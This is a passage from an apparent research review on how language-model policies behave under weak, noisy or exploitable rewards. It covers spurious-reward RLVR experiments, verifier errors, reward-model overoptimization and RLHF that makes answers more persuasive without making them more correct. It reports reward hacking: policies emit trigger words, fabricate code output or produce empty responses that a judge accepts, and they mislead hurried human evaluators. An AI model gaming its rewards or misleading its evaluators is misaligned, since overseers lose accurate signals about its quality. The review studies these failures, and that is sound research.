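In the first row, the shared concept reduces invented clauses from 10% to 4% on prompts where the reward model doesn't detect them. In the second, it outweighs a reward that favours the wrong summary. In the last row, the shared concept does harm, because large errors on one half of the prompts also make the policy worse on the other half.

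None of this violates the data processing inequality, because the reference policy already contained the distinction, and the rewards on checkable prompts favored strengthening it.

The benefit occurs only if the policy cannot treat the two kinds of prompt differently or has not yet learned to. A flexible policy achieves a higher training objective by adjusting its behavior on each kind separately. When scores tie, the KL penalty pulls its odds back to 9 to 1. Similarly, weak-to-strong students may avoid copying a supervisor's error only until they have enough labels or training to fit it.

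For a real language model to benefit from this carry-over, several conditions would have to hold:

- The reference policy must already represent the distinction, and the same features must influence its responses in both situations.
- The rewards must strengthen that concept more than any rival that earns the same scores. "Don't invent clauses" and "don't invent clauses that a rater would catch" recommend the same behaviour wherever raters can check, but not elsewhere.
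- Errors in the other scores must not outweigh the correct rewards.
- Training must end, or the network's limits must intervene, before the policy learns to exploit the cases that raters can't check.

The second condition is probably the hardest to verify. It involves the same ambiguity Christiano and colleagues describe between an honest reporter and one that simulates a human. A policy could earn perfect scores on every checkable summary while becoming better at inventing clauses that nobody catches. Only experiments can show whether language models tend toward the honest concept, since the mathematics allows either.

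## Experiments on policies trained with weak or faulty rewards

A policy that improves under a faulty reward may have learned from the correct part of the reward, or training may only have led it to use more of what it already knew. A single training run can't distinguish these explanations, so the most useful experiments vary the reward or give the same reward to models with different pretraining.

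Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program called a verifier checks each answer, usually to a mathematics or coding problem, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can deliberately corrupt the verifier and still grade the trained policy against the real answer key.

### Rewards with no information in them

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized for mathematics, with several substitutes for correct rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The table shows the improvement after 300 training steps.

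| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A policy rewarded by coin toss scored about 71% in mathematics, even though a coin toss has zero mutual information with the right answer. A policy can therefore be better informed than its reward. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the model's knowledge of mathematics came from pretraining, not from the reward.

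The same rewards nearly always failed on models from other families. Llama and OLMo2 models did not improve or got worse with random rewards, and the OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct ones. Shao and colleagues looked for a possible explanation in Qwen2.5-Math's prior and found that the model often wrote Python code to work through a problem, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

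If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score to 59.5%, producing a little under half of the gain. Its actual contribution was probably larger, because accuracy improved most on the questions where the model switched to code. Those questions accounted for 58% of the total gain, averaged over the different rewards. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

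It is less obvious why random rewards would encourage any habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question, then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Random rewards should favor no habit on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much a round of updates can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token can go from 80% to 96%, or from 5% to 6%, so common habits have more room to grow. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced the same rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps, although individual runs drifted up or down by chance.

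### Contaminated tests and other explanations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from a newer test that it can't have seen in pretraining.

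They then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without any reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that faulty rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this hypothesis. Their substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

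Part of the gain may not require memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower when questions are in the official chat format, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored its score without that format. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning should at least show that it beats prompting with a few examples, which requires no training.

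The wrong-answer reward also reinforced some correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the dataset and excluded 16.4% of its supposedly incorrect labels, mostly because the answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent one. After training on the remaining labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did no better than with the format reward, and scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but when each had several, the untrained model was more likely to get at least one right, by up to 6.1 points. Training had concentrated the model on answers it already favoured and made some correct answers less likely.

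Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping explanation and the claim that contamination accounts for all the gains from random rewards. They derive a limit on the learning signal that clipping can provide and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything. Clipping does make the model's outputs less varied, but they find that this doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and propose that such gains depend on how strong the model already is.

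*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, treats the dispute as open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. In all of the explanations, though, the useful information is in the prior, as a coding habit, a memorized answer or general skill. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports this with checkpoints from a model's training. Early checkpoints barely improved with correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and at a stage that developers call mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, although someone has to consult the answer key to know which runs to keep.

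Shao and colleagues added a warning to the February 2026 version of their abstract that large gains from random rewards need not reflect any real improvement in capability. The experiments refute the claim that the reward limits what a policy can know. They give much less support to the hope that training will repair a policy whose reward is uninformative, because nothing in the reward made training strengthen good behavior rather than bad.

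### Verifiers that make random errors

Real verifiers are usually right, and the effect of their errors depends on whether those errors are random or systematic, as it does for a student that learns from weak labels. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate f₁ and rejects right ones at a rate f₂, and its errors depend on nothing else. The average reward is 1 − f₂ for a right answer and f₁ for a wrong one. The difference is

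J = 1 − f₁ − f₂

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, J is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The policy still gets more reward on average for right answers, but the signal is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. When J is 0, the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and when J is negative, it trains the policy to give wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. The starting score is suspiciously low, because the same model scored 41.6% before training in Shao and colleagues' experiments. More than half of the increase may therefore have come from learning to present an answer properly, which would weaken the evidence for carry-over. A Llama model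 of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts slower learning.

Random errors in the reward do more harm when training includes a KL penalty. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right answer by exp(reward difference/β), where the difference is between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. Random errors shrink that difference from 1 to J. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and β is 0.5. With an accurate verifier, the best policy is right 88% of the time. With J = 0.2, it is right only 60% of the time, and longer training won't help. A student trained on weak labels can average out random errors completely, but under a KL penalty the reward difference stays smaller while the pull toward the reference policy remains just as strong.

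### Verifiers that a policy can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier to test their effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers, which the models initially got right about 20% of the time. The table includes final accuracies where Gupta and Joshi list them.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
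|---|---|
| None | Rises to 85.6% |
| Random errors | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Stops rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

Wrong rejections did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, for example, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Wrong acceptances did more harm. The verifier that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and the policy can't learn from a reward that is the same for every answer.

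The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to get "python" into its answers, the model wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that two properties of the model's prior largely predict the outcome, namely how often the rewarded behaviour appears before training and whether answers that contain it are more or less accurate than average. The same faulty reward can therefore ruin one policy and improve another. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math for every response containing "python", its accuracy rose because its code was usually helpful.

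A verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. This was apparently because it taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low. A policy can do far worse than the initial error rate suggests because it can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

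Using an accurate verifier on one step in ten was enough to stop accuracy from levelling off early. Egashira and colleagues had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the policy in most cases kept producing the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Policies also learn to exploit verifier errors that experimenters did not introduce deliberately. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a language model acting as verifier approved responses that only sounded like the start of an argument. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A third study found that judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. An accuracy of about 80%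 would be quite good for a supervisor in most weak-to-strong experiments.

### Optimizing against a learned reward model

RLHF has no correct answers to check against, so true quality is harder to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a method that later work still uses. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human, and its scores are treated as true quality. Researchers train a proxy reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimize a policy against the proxy and track the scores from both models.

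The gold score typically rises and then falls. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain under reinforcement learning follows

gain = d × (a − b log d)

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55 it is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from.

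Gao and colleagues also tested whether a stronger policy benefits more from a weak reward model. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. So the larger policy neither exploited the proxy's errors more nor overcame them. It probably gained less because it already wrote better responses and had less room to improve. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence about what happens when the policy is far more capable than its reward model.

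Some verifiers do get worse as the models they judge improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. If it accepted 95% of right answers from both, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. The test didn't involve training a policy, but it suggests one reason a reward that works for one generation of models may fail for the next.

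Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The same formula fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so a more capable policy has some advantage in this setting.

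More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. In the most generous case, with p = 1 and no effective limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons the maximum is 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

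The proof assumes that the reference policy chooses responses without regard to their quality and that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. These assumptions exclude the prior, much as Cao's bound on error does. The experiments include one because the proxies were pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proxies had to score responses to unseen prompts, where they would have gained nothing under the proof's assumptions. Pretraining let them generalize, but with diminishing returns. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well.

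Aouad and colleagues had a fixed model write up to 8,192 responses per prompt, then either picked the response with the highest proxy score or reweighted the responses according to the KL formula. Because they did not train a policy, their results measure selection from what the reference policy already writes and do not capture any way training might strengthen a concept across many prompts.

### Answers that persuade people

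*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators and tasks with known answers rather than a gold reward model. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. For the reading task, the reward came from human preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

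After RLHF, the models were no better at either task, but people were more likely to believe them, even though the researchers hadn't asked the models to mislead anyone. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

A made-up example shows how this can look like progress to someone who sees only the ratings. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 64% of them, overall approval rises 12 points to 72% with no change in accuracy.

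These models had learned from pretraining to answer some of the questions correctly, so the prior contained a distinction between right and wrong answers that hurried evaluators often missed. RLHF could have strengthened this distinction, for example if a single concept of accuracy governed all of a model's answers. On these tasks, it made the models more persuasive but not more accurate. They kept the skill they had, which fits the prediction that training doesn't change a distinction that has no effect on the reward.

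### Rewards without human labels

Some researchers drop the external supervisor and reward a policy for agreeing with itself. In one version, the policy answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because wrong answers vary, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still rightly earns no reward. If the right answer is 20 and ten attempts produce 12 three times and seven other wrong numbers once each, the label is wrong but seven of the ten rewards are right.

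On small sets of problems, this can work very well. In one study it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, though Qwen had partly memorized this test. Longer training on larger sets tends to collapse. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy may also not show what a policy has lost. Across three models, it stayed level or rose even though 21.6% of problems became unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% became newly solvable.

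A little outside information helps a lot. When a majority answer counted only if a proof checker confirmed it, the policy did about as well as one trained on the true answers (35.4% against 35.6% on average for one model). In another experiment, using correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse, provided that the researchers selected those problems deliberately rather than at random.

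Wen, Ankner and colleagues ran the most ambitious test for preferences, on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labeled 5,000 pairs of responses with their method, which searches for labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. The only human guidance about what to prefer was a sentence asking which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model built from the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

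On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The pretrained version of the policy model produced the new labels, so apart from the one-sentence instruction, they added no information about human values that the model didn't already have. The reward trained the model to write the kind of responses it could already judge to be good. This is the clearest case so far of a policy learning preferences from its prior through a reward model.

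However, the judge was another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus. If it shared a bias with the reward model used in training, the assistant would have scored well for the wrong reasons. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to exploit one judge during training and also fooled the separate, supposedly reliable judge that graded them, with a win rate of nearly 90% on a creative writing test. The method also fails on preferences the model has no basis for guessing, so an assistant that matches the human-supervised one on average may not match it on everything people care about.

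### Transferring what a weak model has learned

Instead of having a strong model imitate a weak one's answers, several recent methods transfer only the change that reinforcement learning made to the weak model. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, survey four of them:

- Direct-OPD compares the weak model before and after its training. The strong model writes responses and earns a higher reward for those that the training made more likely.
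- W2S-OPD adds the difference between two versions of the weak model to the strong model's own predictions, then trains the strong model to match the result.
- OPRD gives the strong model ordinary rewards from a verifier and uses the weak model's change to adjust how strongly it learns from them.
- Weak-to-strong search leaves the strong model unaltered and uses the difference between a tuned and an untuned weak model to guide what it writes.

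A strong model can gain more from copying how training changed a weak model than from imitating the weak model itself. Suppose the strong model gives the better of two responses a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and training has moved the weak model from 50% to 67%, which doubles its odds. Imitating the weak model would lower the strong model to 67%, while doubling its own odds would raise it to 8 to 1, or 89%.

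This works because, under the KL formula, the change in the weak model's log probability equals the reward it was trained on divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. The weak model's prior cancels out, so the strong model combines its own prior with that reward. Any errors in the reward remain, so if a verifier rewarded the weak model for saying "Certainly", the change also favors "Certainly".

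Liang and colleagues' own method, Allspark, trains a weak model to be a useful partner. Two copies of the weak model take turns adding to a chain of reasoning, and one copy learns from whether the final answer is correct. A stronger model then replaces the other copy, without further training of either model.

With small models, adding a trained partner made little difference. Qwen3-4B alone solved 96.9% of the mathematics questions and 81.2% of the reasoning questions. With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter partner, it solved 96.1% and 82.8%. Each set had 128 questions, so the differences are one question lost and two gained. An untrained partner lowered both scores, so the training at least stopped the weak model from reducing performance overall.

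Larger models did better on 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 when paired with a smaller model. Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, improved from 78.1% to 81.6% at its best settings with a partner less than a third of its size. The same partner raised Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on how long Nemotron could think. Some of these gains may come from the procedure rather than the partner, because paired models had to stop and answer at the reasoning limit, while a model working alone had to reach an answer unprompted.

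These tests used an accurate reward, and only the model trained on it was weak. They bear on whether a strong model can use a weaker model's skills, not on whether it can overcome a faulty reward.

### Checkable skills and human preferences

The evidence looks different once the studies are sorted by what the policy was supposed to recover and who judged the result.

| Goal | Study | Judge | Result |
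|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable skill | Shao and colleagues | Answer key | Large gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math, few elsewhere |
| Checkable skill | Egashira and colleagues | Answer key | Recovery from random errors, but plateaus or collapse when the policy can exploit them |
| Checkable skill | Liang and colleagues | Answer key | Gains for large models, little change for small ones |
| Preferences, tested on facts | Wen, Zhong and colleagues | Answer key and people | More convincing, no more correct |
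| Preferences | Aouad and colleagues | Larger reward model | Slow gains from more comparisons |
| Preferences | Wen, Ankner and colleagues | Larger reward model | Matches human supervision on average |

Every convincing case of a policy recovering from a corrupted reward involves a skill with checkable answers. Policies can generalize unusually well on these skills, because right answers to a problem match each other more often than wrong ones do, and a method that works on one problem tends to work on the next. A reward that is right slightly more often than not can therefore still push the policy in a consistent direction. Preferences have less of this structure, since several responses may be acceptable and the errors that matter most are those that many raters share.

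The evidence for the successes with preferences is also weaker, because the final judge was a model with preferences of its own. Wen, Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by training on preferences and testing on facts, and they found no carry-over from one to the other.

Gupta and Joshi describe another problem with training on rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the policy hadn't met, and these wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% of newly awarded ones during training. A strong judge largely avoided this, so the policy did satisfy more of the rubric. Yet other judges who compared responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts. The rubric left out things that mattered, and the policy's prior did not make up for them.

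None of these studies isolates a value that the policy learned in pretraining but the reward model doesn't capture. An experiment could do this with the contract summaries, using a reference policy that usually avoids inventing clauses and a reward model that can detect invented clauses on only some prompts. Graders with access to the contracts would count the invented clauses on both kinds of prompt during training. If the count fell on both, the policy would have learned to be faithful in general. If it fell where the reward model could detect invented clauses but rose elsewhere, the policy would have learned to be faithful only where the reward model could check.
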